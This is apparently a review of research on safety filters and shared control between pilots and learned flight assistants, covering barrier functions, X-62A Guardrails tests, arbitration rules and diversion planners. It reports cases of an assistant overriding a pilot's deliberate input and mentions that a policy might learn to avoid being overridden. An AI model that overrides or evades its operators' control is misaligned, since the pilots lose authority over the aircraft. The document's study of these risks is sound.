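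A control barrier function makes it possible to intervene gradually. It is a function h(x) that measures the remaining safety margin, so it is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which the margin changes when the aircraft receives command u. Then h is a control barrier function if, for every x in the safe set, there is some command u with

ḣ(x, u) > −αh(x)

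Here α is a positive constant, though the general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. There is always a command that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than a permitted rate, which falls to zero as the margin runs out.

A safety filter uses this condition to correct the main controller. Molnar and colleagues write the filter as a small optimisation problem:

choose the u closest to u_requested, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

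If the requested command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose for simplicity that the aircraft can change its descent rate instantly, so that h is just its height above the minimum. With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 500 ft above the minimum may descend at up to 50 ft per second, or 3,000 ft/min. The limit falls to 1,200 ft/min at 200 ft above the minimum and 300 ft/min at 50 ft above. If a learned controller keeps commanding 1,750 ft/min, the filter does nothing until the aircraft is about 290 ft above the minimum, and then gradually reduces the descent rate.

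Real aircraft take time to respond, so finding a suitable h is the hard part. In one of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, an aircraft flew towards a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. Their first barrier function included position and velocity but not bank angle, so the filter never commanded the aircraft to roll into a turn. Instead, it slowed the aircraft to a stop in front of the boundary, which satisfied the equations but is impossible for a real aeroplane. When they used a second barrier function that included the rate of turn, the simulated aircraft banked and turned away.

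### Guardrails on the X-62A

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues report what they believe is the first use of a method based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They tested their system, Guardrails, on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research, at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024.

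Guardrails doesn't search for the closest safe command. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = exp(−βh)

When the safety margin h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. When h is zero or negative, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to have a noticeable effect.

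To find h, the computer predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre immediately, and takes the smallest margin along that path. It also checks that the aircraft could complete the manoeuvre in the time covered by the prediction. If there are several limits, it uses the one with the smallest margin. Calculating h this way avoids working out the whole safe set in advance, which is very difficult for an aircraft model with many variables.

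The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence without bringing it closer to a height limit. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the turn has a radius of about 2.4 km and takes about 37 seconds, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary would have to start turning at least 2.4 km away.

As an example of the blend, suppose that the pilot pushes the nose down, requesting 0.5 g, while the backup asks for 1.5 g. If β = 0.5 and h = 1, then λ = exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and the command is

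0.39 × 0.5 g + 0.61 × 1.5 g ≈ 1.1 g

The same two requests give different commands at other margins:

| Margin h | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.6 g |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.9 g |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 g |

Level flight requires 1 g. If both requests did not change, they would balance at λ = 0.5, where h is about 1.4, so the aircraft would tend to level off before it reached the limit.

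The blend can also alter commands that are already safe. If the pilot pulled up at 2 g with λ at 0.61, the formula would give only about 1.7 g. A filter that made the smallest necessary change would not alter a safe pull-up. In the flight tests this effect was brief, because λ fell quickly once the pilot turned away from a limit.

### What happened in the flight tests

The flights covered 14 test points, and on many of them the pilot tried to break the limits. In the first type of test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g by capping the command. The measured load went over the limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's.

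The next test set a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. Starting just below 21,000 ft, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

In a geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary and Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side. With λ close to 1, Guardrails reduced these commands to small ones and the aircraft stayed parallel to the boundary.

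Later tests involved more than one limit at once. In one, the pilot approached a geofence and the floor at the same time, with the nose about five degrees down. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded 1 to 3 g to stop the descent. The test ended when the pilot took over. Another test lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break the geofence, floor and load limits. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and above the floor, but again went slightly over the load limits.

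Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. This is good evidence that the method can work on a real jet, but far too few trials to show that failures are rare. The reported successes also include tests with small load violations.

During the flights, when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also started to act fairly far from the floor, which restricted the pilot earlier than necessary. Increasing λ more sharply near the limit could reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues chose not to because it would leave the pilot with less control there.

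The model behind the guarantee was also simple. It treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind, and assumed that the nose always pointed along the flight path. It didn't predict changes in airspeed either, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The paper suggests preventing this by adding limits on pitch and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The proof shows that the blend keeps the modelled aircraft safe, so applying the proof to the real aircraft requires evidence that the differences between the two don't affect safety.

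A human supplied the commands in every test, although Guardrails can also accept them from an AI agent. The proof depends little on where the commands come from. But the bobbing depended on how the pilot's commands interacted with the backup's, and a neural network might push against a limit faster or more persistently than a person would. Tests with a human pilot therefore can't show how well an aircraft would fly with a neural network and Guardrails together.

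### Learned controllers in simulation

In 2024, Molnar and colleagues tested a similar filter on a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. The network had been trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given height, heading and speed, and the researchers placed another aircraft in its way. The filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The test was useful because the filter relied on a simple model of aircraft motion, while the simulator used a much more detailed one based on flight data.

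The detailed simulation covered only collision avoidance, and the proof doesn't account for limits on how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre. Tuning the filter by hand kept the commands reasonable. Capping the filter's output would remove the guarantee, because the capped command might be too weak to keep the aircraft safe. Guardrails deals with this by checking a backup manoeuvre that uses only permitted commands.

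Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, combined a learned policy with a conventional controller to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. Sliding-mode control, the conventional part, pushes strongly towards a target whenever the aircraft deviates from it. The combined command is

learned command + ζ × sliding-mode command

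where ζ is either 0 or 1. The correction switches on when any of three angles is more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from its target. It switches off only once the error has fallen below a smaller threshold, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. A separate filter also limits how far and how fast the learned policy can move the control surfaces.

The learned policy alone recovered fastest but moved the control surfaces jerkily. Sliding-mode control alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer. The combination was almost as fast as the learned policy and moved the surfaces much more smoothly. In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting conditions, the combination consistently reached the target, and its final angle of attack was off by about 0.2 degrees on average.

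The proof of stability requires ζ multiplied by a constant gain to be larger than the combined effect of the learned policy's errors and outside disturbances, which is impossible when ζ is 0. Sayyed and Sinha chose the switching threshold from errors they observed in training, so the proof doesn't cover the periods when the learned policy flies alone. They also used simplified control-surface dynamics and only one training run.

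Their correction also has a different purpose from a floor or a geofence. It pulls the aircraft towards a target attitude, but would not stop the aircraft from descending below 9,000 ft during the recovery.

### What a pilot can change in flight

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. They can also choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers, which allows low flying with less protection. These choices are easy to understand, but none of them lets a pilot enter a new minimum height.

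Filters could, in principle, let pilots change limits during a flight. In Guardrails, the altitude floor is one number in the calculation of h, and the computer predicts the backup path repeatedly during the flight. If the captain raised the floor from 9,000 to 11,000 ft, the next calculation could use the new value without retraining the learned controller. Molnar and colleagues' barrier functions can also change with time to account for moving traffic or an updated geofence. The published Guardrails tests didn't focus on changing limits during a flight, but the X-62A flew again in April 2026 with limits that users could set.

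How easily a system can accept a new limit depends on how it represents the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers sometimes calculate a safe set before the flight, which saves computing time in the air. But they may then have to recalculate it for a new limit. A system that predicts its backup path during the flight only needs new values for the prediction, although predictions become less reliable further ahead.

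### When a new limit is impossible to keep

A pilot can enter a floor that is below the aircraft and still impossible to keep. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 200 m/s with its nose 10 degrees down, and the strongest pull-up allowed is 2 g. One g offsets gravity, leaving about 1 g to curve the flight path upwards. The path is then roughly part of a circle with radius

200² ÷ 9.81 ≈ 4,080 m

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

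4,080 × (1 − cos 10°) ≈ 62 m

The aircraft loses about 200 ft during the pull-up. If the captain enters a floor 100 ft below the aircraft, it will go about 100 ft below that floor, even if the pull-up begins at once. The aircraft is descending at about 35 m/s, so every second of delay adds roughly another 35 m to the overshoot.

If the captain has also asked for no more than 1.2 g to protect the passengers, the same recovery takes about 300 m, or nearly 1,000 ft, so the aircraft may be unable to stay above a floor that it could respect at 2 g. Molnar and colleagues note that researchers still can't determine in general when several barriers can work together without requiring contradictory commands.

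If a pilot enters a floor 500 ft above the aircraft, the response depends on the filter's design. Under the barrier condition with α = 0.1, the margin h is −500 ft and has to grow by at least 50 ft per second. The filter would therefore require a climb of at least 3,000 ft/min, even if the aircraft couldn't manage it. The Guardrails formula would set λ to 1 and give full control to the backup, a level turn. Unless the designers also gave that turn a new target height, the aircraft could turn round and stay below the floor.

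A better design would check the new limit before accepting it. The computer already predicts the recovery path, so it could alert the captain that the aircraft will go about 100 ft below the floor she has entered. It could then offer the highest floor the aircraft can still stay above, or treat her entry as an instruction to climb and enforce the new floor once the aircraft is above it. The old floor should remain in force until she chooses, because removing it would leave her with less protection than she had before her entry.

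### Why a filter can't supply a preference or a goal

A filter compares the learned controller's command with the limits and changes it if necessary. It cannot judge which of two permitted routes is better. If the captain asks for a smoother ride, the filter will still pass on a command that leads into rough air if it is within the limits. Designers can weight the filter's corrections to favor turning over climbing, for example, but this has no effect when the requested command is already safe.

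A separate safety layer can enforce some vetoes. For example, if the captain refuses a left turn, the layer can temporarily limit heading or bank. It can't choose an alternative, so the learned controller has to find another route, and it may keep commanding the left turn if it isn't given the veto as an input.

The same is true of a new destination. If the controller has no input for the new airport, it will keep flying the aircraft towards the old one while the filter keeps the aircraft above 9,000 ft. Putting a geofence around the old airport wouldn't solve the problem. In one of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, the planned route crossed a geofence. The filter turned the aircraft along the boundary and never stopped intervening, because the controller was still steering towards the original route.

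Designers can reduce this conflict by supplying the floor to both the learned controller and the filter. The controller can then plan a route above the floor, and the filter can step in if the controller gets it wrong. Designers can also include the filter in training, which researchers often call shielding, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The controller then practices in the situations that the filter's corrections create, which it might otherwise meet for the first time in flight.

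## Who should prevail when the pilot and a learned assistant give different control inputs?

The pilot should prevail when the disagreement is about where to go or what to avoid, because she may have information that the assistant lacks. Learned assistants have made novice drone pilots much more successful, but most of the rules researchers have used to combine the two sets of commands don't guarantee that the pilot can override the assistant.

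Arbitration is the rule that decides which command reaches the aircraft when the pilot and the automation both supply one. The aircraft needs this rule even when both commands are within every limit. Suppose the assistant in the invented descent starts a left turn, and the captain turns the control wheel right because of the traffic. Both turns keep the aircraft above 9,000 ft, so a filter that enforced only the minimum height would accept either.

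### Five ways to combine two commands

Researchers call it "shared autonomy" when a person and an automated assistant work on the same task, often by controlling the same vehicle. The table shows what five arbitration rules would do if the assistant commanded a 20-degree bank to the left. The captain asks for 20 degrees to the right in the middle column, and centres the wheel to refuse the turn in the last column.

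| Rule | Captain steers right | Captain centres the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, with the captain in control | 20° right | wings level |
| Switching, with the assistant in control | 20° left | 20° left |
| Blending, with equal weights | wings level | 10° left |
| Forces felt through the wheel | right, if she overpowers the motor | level, if she holds the wheel there |
| Added correction of 20° left | wings level | 20° left |
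| Nearest acceptable action | right, if the assistant rates it highly enough | level, on the same condition |

When control switches between the pilot and the assistant, who prevails depends on what triggers the switch. Air-Guardian, which MIT researchers presented in 2023, uses eye tracking to locate the pilot's attention and saliency maps to locate a neural network's. According to MIT News, the human steers while both attend to the same thing, and the computer takes over if the human is distracted or misses something. Under this rule, a captain searching the sky for traffic that only the air traffic controller has mentioned might count as distracted, and the computer could take over just when she has the better information.

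Blending multiplies each command by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are equal and the assistant commands 20 degrees of left bank, the pilot has to command more than 20 degrees of right bank before the aircraft banks right. The weights can vary during the flight, as in the Guardrails system, where they depend on the distance to a limit.

Alternatively, a motor can push the stick or wheel towards the assistant's command while the aircraft follows that control's position. The pilot can feel the disagreement and overpower the motor if it is weak enough. *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that combined haptic feedback (sensations felt through the controls) with a safety filter in a simulated drone flight through a forest.

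An assistant of this kind adds a correction to the pilot's command instead of replacing it. Training can keep the corrections small on average, but a large one can still cancel or reverse the pilot's command. If designers capped the correction at 10 degrees, the captain in the example would always get at least 10 degrees of right bank.

None of these rules fully implements a veto, because a veto rules out an option for some time, while moving the wheel only gives a command for the present moment. When the captain relaxes her grip, the assistant can command the same left turn again unless the system has recorded that left turns are off limits.

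### Choosing the nearest acceptable action

The last rule in the table comes from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their assistant, which they call a copilot, estimates a value Q for each available action: the total future reward it can expect after taking that action, given the situation and the pilot's command. An action a is acceptable if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min)

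Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions, and α is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The copilot chooses the acceptable action most similar to what the pilot asked for.

Suppose the copilot scores a left turn at 10, holding the heading at 8, a right turn at 3 and a steep dive at 0. The captain asks for a right turn, which the designers count as closer to holding the heading than to a left turn.

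| Tolerance α | Value an action needs | Acceptable actions | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | left | turns left |
| 0.3 | 7 | left, hold | holds its heading |
| 0.8 | 2 | left, hold, right | turns right |
| 1 | 0 | all four | turns right |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the captain avoids the left turn but doesn't get the right turn she asked for. Even avoiding the left turn depends on the copilot's values. If holding the heading were worth only 6, the left turn would be the only acceptable action, and the aircraft would turn towards the traffic.

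The tolerance is also hard to interpret, because the worst action affects which actions are acceptable. If the dive were worth −100 instead of 0, a tolerance of 0.3 would accept any action worth at least −23, including the right turn. If the dive weren't on the list, the right turn would be the worst action and would be acceptable only with a tolerance of 1. The captain's control over an ordinary choice between left and right therefore depends on how bad another manoeuvre is, even when no one is considering it.

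Reddy and colleagues had a good reason for keeping the copilot close to the pilot's command. People steer by watching what their commands do and adjusting them. If a copilot keeps ignoring those commands, the pilot can't do this, and her commands get worse.

### What happened when people flew with learned assistants

Reddy and colleagues first tested their copilot with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags. The copilot had no direct information about where the flags were. Each participant played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, at a tolerance of 0.6. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with its help. The participants and copilot together succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often. Participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in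 steadying the craft at the expense of landing it.

The researchers then asked four people to land a real drone indoors with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot received the position of the landing pad but not the choice of object. The pilots again did better with the copilot, although Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because so few people took part.

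*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes a copilot that adds corrections to the pilot's commands. Training rewarded it for avoiding crashes, staying within bounds and keeping its corrections small, but gave it no information about the pilot's goal. In a study with 16 people, the same copilot helped them both to land in Lunar Lander and to fly to a target in mid-air. In a second study, 16 people flew a simulated drone to a target. The copilot significantly reduced crashes for 11 of them but significantly increased successes for only seven. A common observation was that it often overrode commands to stabilise the drone, so more attempts ran out of time.

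An assistant can avoid almost every crash by usually preventing the pilot from reaching the target. In one test, a simulated pilot that was slow to change its commands reached the target 68% of the time and crashed 23% of the time without help. With a copilot that had trained alongside that pilot, it crashed less than 1% of the time but reached the target only 6% of the time.

Two studies with real drones found the largest improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on whichever platform the researchers named in a grid of nine. They stood about 11 metres from the grid, where it was hard to judge the drone's distance. The drone flew at the average of the velocities that the pilot and the assistant commanded. With the assistant, the success rate rose from 51.4% to 98.2% and the average landing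 error fell from 33 cm to 9 cm.

However, 21% of the participants said they were unsure what the assistant was doing, and 18% disliked the way it landed automatically when the drone was close to a platform. Some wanted to readjust the drone's position first. Participants also took more risks as they came to trust the assistant. Four of the five failed landings with assistance came in the last four of each person's ten attempts. Five failures are too few to establish a trend, but the average landing error also rose significantly, from 8 to 11 cm.

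The 2023 study by Backman and colleagues added an inspection task, in which 29 participants had to photograph a platform, and let them turn the drone as well as move it. With the assistant, success rose from 17% to 96% for landings and from 54% to 96% for inspections. Participants always flew unassisted last, so practice should have improved those results, although tiredness or reliance on the assistant could have worsened them. Adding red and green lights that showed when the drone was ready for the task made the assistant's behaviour easier to understand.

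These are good results for novices doing tasks they found difficult. They are weaker evidence about whether pilots can direct the assistant, because the researchers measured whether people completed an assigned task, not whether they could overrule the assistant. The closest test was an outdoor demonstration in which the 2023 study's first author deliberately tried to land on an obstacle. The assistant commanded the opposite motion and stopped the drone from descending, which in effect gave it a veto over the pilot. The researchers counted this as a success, which is reasonable for an ordinary flight. But if the pilot had chosen the obstacle because the battery was failing, the same response would have been dangerous.

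### Inferring what the pilot wants

An assistant that hasn't been told the goal may try to infer it from the pilot's control inputs. One method uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible goal after every command:

P(goal | command) is proportional to P(command | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an assistant considers two airports, A to the left and B to the right, and starts with equal probabilities. It assumes that a pilot going to B will steer right 80% of the time and that a pilot going to A will do so 20% of the time. After one command to the right, the probability of B is 80%. After a second, treated as independent of the first, it is

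0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If the captain is still going to A and has steered right only to avoid traffic, the calculation gives the same 94%, because it cannot represent avoiding traffic. If she is heading for a third airport, its probability stays at zero however long she steers towards it, because the probabilities cover only the listed goals.

Reddy and colleagues found that Bayesian inference of the pilot's goal worked better than giving the network the pilot's raw commands, if the possible goals were known and the assumptions about the pilot were roughly correct. Schaff and Walter point out that goals may be too numerous to list, unknown in advance, or liable to change. They add that inference tends to work only once the pilot is near the goal, which limits how much the assistant can help.

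In the 2022 drone-landing study, the assistant had no list of goals and inferred the pilot's target from recent commands and camera images. It contributed little until the drone was within 1.5 metres of the target, then more as the drone got closer. In simulation, it sometimes landed the drone on the wrong platform because it had misjudged the pilot's intention. A version that received the correct platform as an input didn't make this mistake. This result strongly supports letting pilots state their goals directly when they have time.

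A pilot with a familiar goal may still give commands in a way the copilot did not encounter in training. Reddy and colleagues trained one copilot with a simulated pilot that flew well but reacted slowly. That copilot failed in all 100 attempts with another simulated pilot, which used the side thrusters to show where it was going but never fired the main engine. A copilot trained with the second pilot succeeded 46% of the time. Schaff and Walter had better results when they trained their copilot with simulated pilots that imitated real novices, including their mistakes.

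### When arbitration adapts to a faulty assistant

An assistant's wrong inference about the pilot's goal can reinforce itself. Backman and colleagues tested an older method by Javdani and colleagues, which steers towards each possible goal in proportion to its estimated probability. When the simulated drone drifted towards the wrong platform, that platform's estimated probability rose, so the assistant steered towards it more strongly.

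Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, describe a similar problem in systems that adjust their assistance to the pilot's workload. They calculate workload from how large the pilot's control inputs are and how fast they change:

workload = (control input)² + (rate of change of control input)²

The system limits the assistance to keep the pilot's workload between an upper and a lower bound, both of which change with the demands of the task. In Uzun and Yildiz's 2025 method, the bounds depended on the aircraft's actual motion, which the assistance affects. If a fault makes the assistant push the nose further and further down, the pilot has to pull harder, which changes her workload, but the aircraft's altered motion also shifts the bounds. The new workload can then fall within the shifted bounds, so the system continues to allow the faulty assistance.

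During the flight, their solution also runs a mathematical model of the same pilot flying the same aircraft without assistance. The system calculates the workload bounds from this model, which a faulty assistant can't affect. Another limit keeps the actual flight close to the modelled one. A filter then changes the assistance as little as possible to satisfy all the limits. In theory, the filter can always do this, because reducing the assistance to zero meets every limit.

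Uzun and Yildiz tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 following a changing pitch-angle target. The table shows the tracking error relative to that of the pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 30.2% lower | 12.9% lower |
| Steadily growing error | 13.8% higher | 0.9% higher |
| Stuck at one value | 7.5% higher | 0.5% lower |
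| Reversed | 61.9% higher | 11.1% higher |
| Amplified 35 times | 76.7% higher | 13.3% lower |

The filter prevented most of the harm from the faults, but it also removed more than half the benefit of a properly working assistant. That may be acceptable on an aircraft, where a fault can do much more harm than slightly worse tracking.

No people took part, the simulated pilot was a simple linear equation, and the assistant was a copy of it rather than a learned policy. The method also requires the target the pilot is following, which is easy to supply in a tracking exercise. If a captain changed targets without telling the system, the modelled pilot would keep following the old one, and the limits would no longer match her intent.

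### After an override

An override through the stick or wheel may last only as long as the pilot keeps pushing, whereas an altitude set on the mode control panel stays set. In Reddy and colleagues' drone experiment, the tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key, so the drone did exactly what the pilot commanded. It was 0 at all other times, so the copilot took over as soon as the pilot let go.

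Under this rule, the captain could turn right, release the wheel and find the aircraft turning left again. If the assistant has no information about the traffic, her override gives it no reason to choose differently. She would have to hold the wheel until the traffic had passed, which is hardly better than disengaging the assistant.

Releasing the controls is also ambiguous, because it could mean "carry on" or "do nothing". In the Lunar Lander study, Reddy and colleagues added a key for the command to do nothing. Pressing it kept the tolerance at 0.6, whereas pressing no key reduced the tolerance to zero. An aircraft would similarly need to distinguish a captain who wants the wings level from one who has simply taken her hands off the controls.

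A pilot who has to keep overriding the same action doesn't really have control over it. Uzun and Yildiz cite a conventional system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a fixed division of authority and faulty sensor data led to repeated unwanted interventions, with catastrophic consequences.

The system would be safer if it treated a deliberate override as an instruction that stays in force. After the captain turned away from the traffic, it could hold her new heading, block left turns and display the block until she cancelled it or accepted a new route. She might forget to cancel it, just as she might forget to lower the altitude setting after crossing the ridge. A time limit would reduce that risk but could expire before the traffic had gone, so the system should alert her before the assistant resumes. The system would also need to distinguish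 a veto from a brief correction. Force on the wheel can show that an input is deliberate, but not how long the captain wants it to apply.

Even when the pilot is ready to hand control back, the assistant may not be able to continue safely. A policy trained without a pilot mostly encounters situations that result from its own actions. An override can leave the aircraft in a steep right bank, well off the planned route, at a speed the policy would never have chosen. The policy's memory, if it has one, may also reflect a left turn that it commanded but the aircraft never made.

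Results from the 2022 drone study suggest that training an assistant with realistic simulated pilots helps. Backman and colleagues trained one assistant with simulated pilots that reacted when its commands disturbed their flight, and that varied in how fast they flew and how sharply they moved the joystick. They trained another with simpler pilots that neither reacted nor varied in these ways. In 1,000 simulated landings with the more realistic pilots, the first assistant succeeded 96.4% of the time and the second 81.6%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the simpler pilots' lack of reactions.

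As with changes of goal, designers could include overrides of different lengths and directions in training. (Whether this could also teach a policy to avoid being overridden is a separate question.) They could also have a conventional autopilot hold heading and height after an override, and let the learned assistant resume only when the aircraft returns to conditions covered in the assistant's training.

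## How should an assistant accept, confirm and negotiate instructions?

An assistant should show the pilot how it has interpreted an instruction and what will happen if it carries the instruction out, and should normally wait for her agreement before changing the route. Simulator studies of diversions, in which a flight has to go to another airport, suggest that pilots like being able to question and adjust an assistant's advice. But many rarely adjust it, and a ready-made recommendation can lead them to overlook whatever the assistant has left out.

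The tools in these studies gave advice but did not fly the aircraft. The results therefore describe how pilot and assistant communicate, and do not show whether a learned policy would then follow the instructions.

### One diversion under five designs

Suppose the runway at the captain's destination has just closed and she can reach two other airports. Airport B is closer, while airport C has a longer runway and better passenger services. Designers have proposed several ways for her to arrange the diversion, and an assistant could combine them.

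| Design | What the captain does | If she is too busy to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Play | calls a "destination closed" procedure and adjusts it | no diversion begins |
| Working agreement | settles the terms before the flight | the assistant does what the terms allow |
| Consent | approves a proposed diversion | the aircraft keeps its old route |
| Veto | rejects a proposed diversion | the aircraft diverts |
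| Adjustable planner | changes how much each factor counts | the list of airports stays on the screen |

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman took the idea of plays from team sports, where a short call starts a routine that everyone has practised. In flight, a play divides a job between the person and the automation. The captain might call the play for a closed destination and add that her 9,000 ft minimum still applies. The assistant would then look for suitable airports and draft the routes, and she would choose one and speak to the controller. This takes far less typing than building a new route, but it works only for events the designers anticipated. If a passenger is also ill, two plays with different priorities might apply.

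In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose working agreements that set out goals, procedures and responsibilities in advance. They base the idea on the teamwork training given to airline crews and report no experiment. An agreement can be conditional. For example, the assistant might follow a route on its own authority until it detects a hazard, then ask the pilot whether to continue. The captain's agreement could let the assistant prepare a diversion whenever an airport closes but require her approval to fly it. It could also set a minimum saving for any proposed route, so that the assistant doesn't propose a new one every time the wind shifts.

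Consent and veto correspond to Billings's management by consent and by exception, and the choice between them matters most when the captain doesn't answer. Suppose she spends 45 seconds talking to the controller just as the assistant proposes airport B. If the assistant needs her consent, the aircraft, at 300 knots, flies another 3.75 nautical miles towards the closed airport and wastes a little fuel. If she has 20 seconds to veto the proposal, the aircraft has already begun to turn by the time she finishes, perhaps without the controller's clearance. The unwanted turn is the more serious mistake, so consent is the better rule for a diversion. A veto is better when waiting is more dangerous, as with the F-16's ground-collision system, which pulls up without the pilot's consent but lets the pilot interrupt.

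A veto can also leave the captain responsible for a decision that the automation had the authority to make. Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016), in *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, call this a double bind. Requiring her consent avoids this only if she actually checks the proposal. Airline crews do such checks with a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". The person about to act says what they intend to do, a colleague compares it with the crew's goals, and both watch the result. An assistant could follow this routine by displaying the right turn towards B before making it.

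### Changing a planner's priorities

With an adjustable planner, the captain can change the reasons for a recommendation instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the planner scores the two airports out of 10 on three factors:

| Airport | Time | Runway | Passenger services |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 8 |

If time has a weight of 0.6 and the other factors 0.2 each, B scores 6.8 and C scores 6.4. If she reduces the weight on time to 0.5 and raises the others to 0.25, B scores 6.25 and C scores 6.75, so the recommendation changes.

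A weight can't replace a limit, however. Suppose B's runway is too short for the aircraft, so its runway score is zero. With a weight of 0.8 on time and 0.1 on each of the other criteria, B still wins by 7.5 to 5.7. The planner has to exclude B before it adds up any scores.

Pilots can also state a broader goal and leave the weights to the assistant. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, a pilot negotiates a new route by choosing a priority such as passenger comfort, airline profit or keeping her own mental workload low. Six pilots evaluated three versions of the assistant, ranging from decision support to closer collaboration. A goal such as comfort is quick to state, but the assistant must then decide how many minutes of delay a smoother flight is worth.

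### NASA's experiments

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends airports for diversions. It rates them on factors such as weather, terrain, distance, fuel and facilities, then combines the ratings into an overall score. Early versions revealed little about the factors or their weights.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested an improved version with two airline pilots and four dispatchers, who support flights from the ground. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft from a ground station in two 50-minute sessions, each requiring about six diversions.

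Participants could call 13 plays for events such as a medical emergency. In one session, each play brought up an electronic checklist that divided the tasks between the person and the automation. A table also showed the factors behind each recommendation, and participants could change the weights with sliders and ask for a new list. In the other session, they received ranked recommendations without the table or sliders and used a paper checklist.

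In one medical emergency, the planner recommended Cheyenne although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre only three nautical miles from the airport. A participant who cared more about landing quickly could raise the weight on arrival time and run the search again.

All six participants preferred the version with the added features. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues also measured how the same participants worked. The table shows average ratings on a nine-point scale.

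| Measure | With added features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Acceptability of the planner's recommendations | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Time for each flight-plan change | 101 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds |

The difference in acceptability could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The participants were also reluctant to let the planner make decisions for them, and one said it still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

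Participants spent some of the extra time reading. Even when they didn't use the sliders, they looked at the planner for 42 seconds, compared with 28 seconds without the added features. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but their measurements don't show this either way. Higher confidence isn't enough to show that the diversions were better, because people can be confident in a poor choice.

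Five of the six participants adjusted the weight on distance for a lavatory fire, but only one or two adjusted any weight for bad weather at the destination, a wheel-well fire or a medical emergency. When nearly everyone corrects the same setting, the play probably has a poor default, which designers should fix so that users don't have to correct it during a fire.

Researchers later put the tools on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator, where 12 airline pilots flew six short scenarios, three with the added features and three without. The features did not significantly change how long pilots took to resolve each event, their rated workload or their awareness of the situation. Five pilots never moved the sliders, and two used them in only one scenario.

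The pilots also became more selective as the events became more serious. In the most serious events, only four of the 12 accepted the top recommendation when they had the added features, and six accepted it without them. Several rejected every airport on the list, so an assistant has to accept a destination that it didn't suggest.

These experiments tested the added features together, so they can't separate the effect of the sliders from that of the electronic checklist. They also provide little evidence about the value of plays, because participants could call plays in both conditions.

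### Recommending an airport or supporting the pilot's reasoning

A planner can give the captain a recommendation to check, or it can help her reach her own decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared these approaches with 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. They divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

- The recommendation group saw up to three recommended airports once an emergency began.
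- The continuous-support group saw possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, highlighted in yellow or red, but no recommendations.
- The combined group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline group had the same table of airport information during an emergency, without highlights or recommendations.

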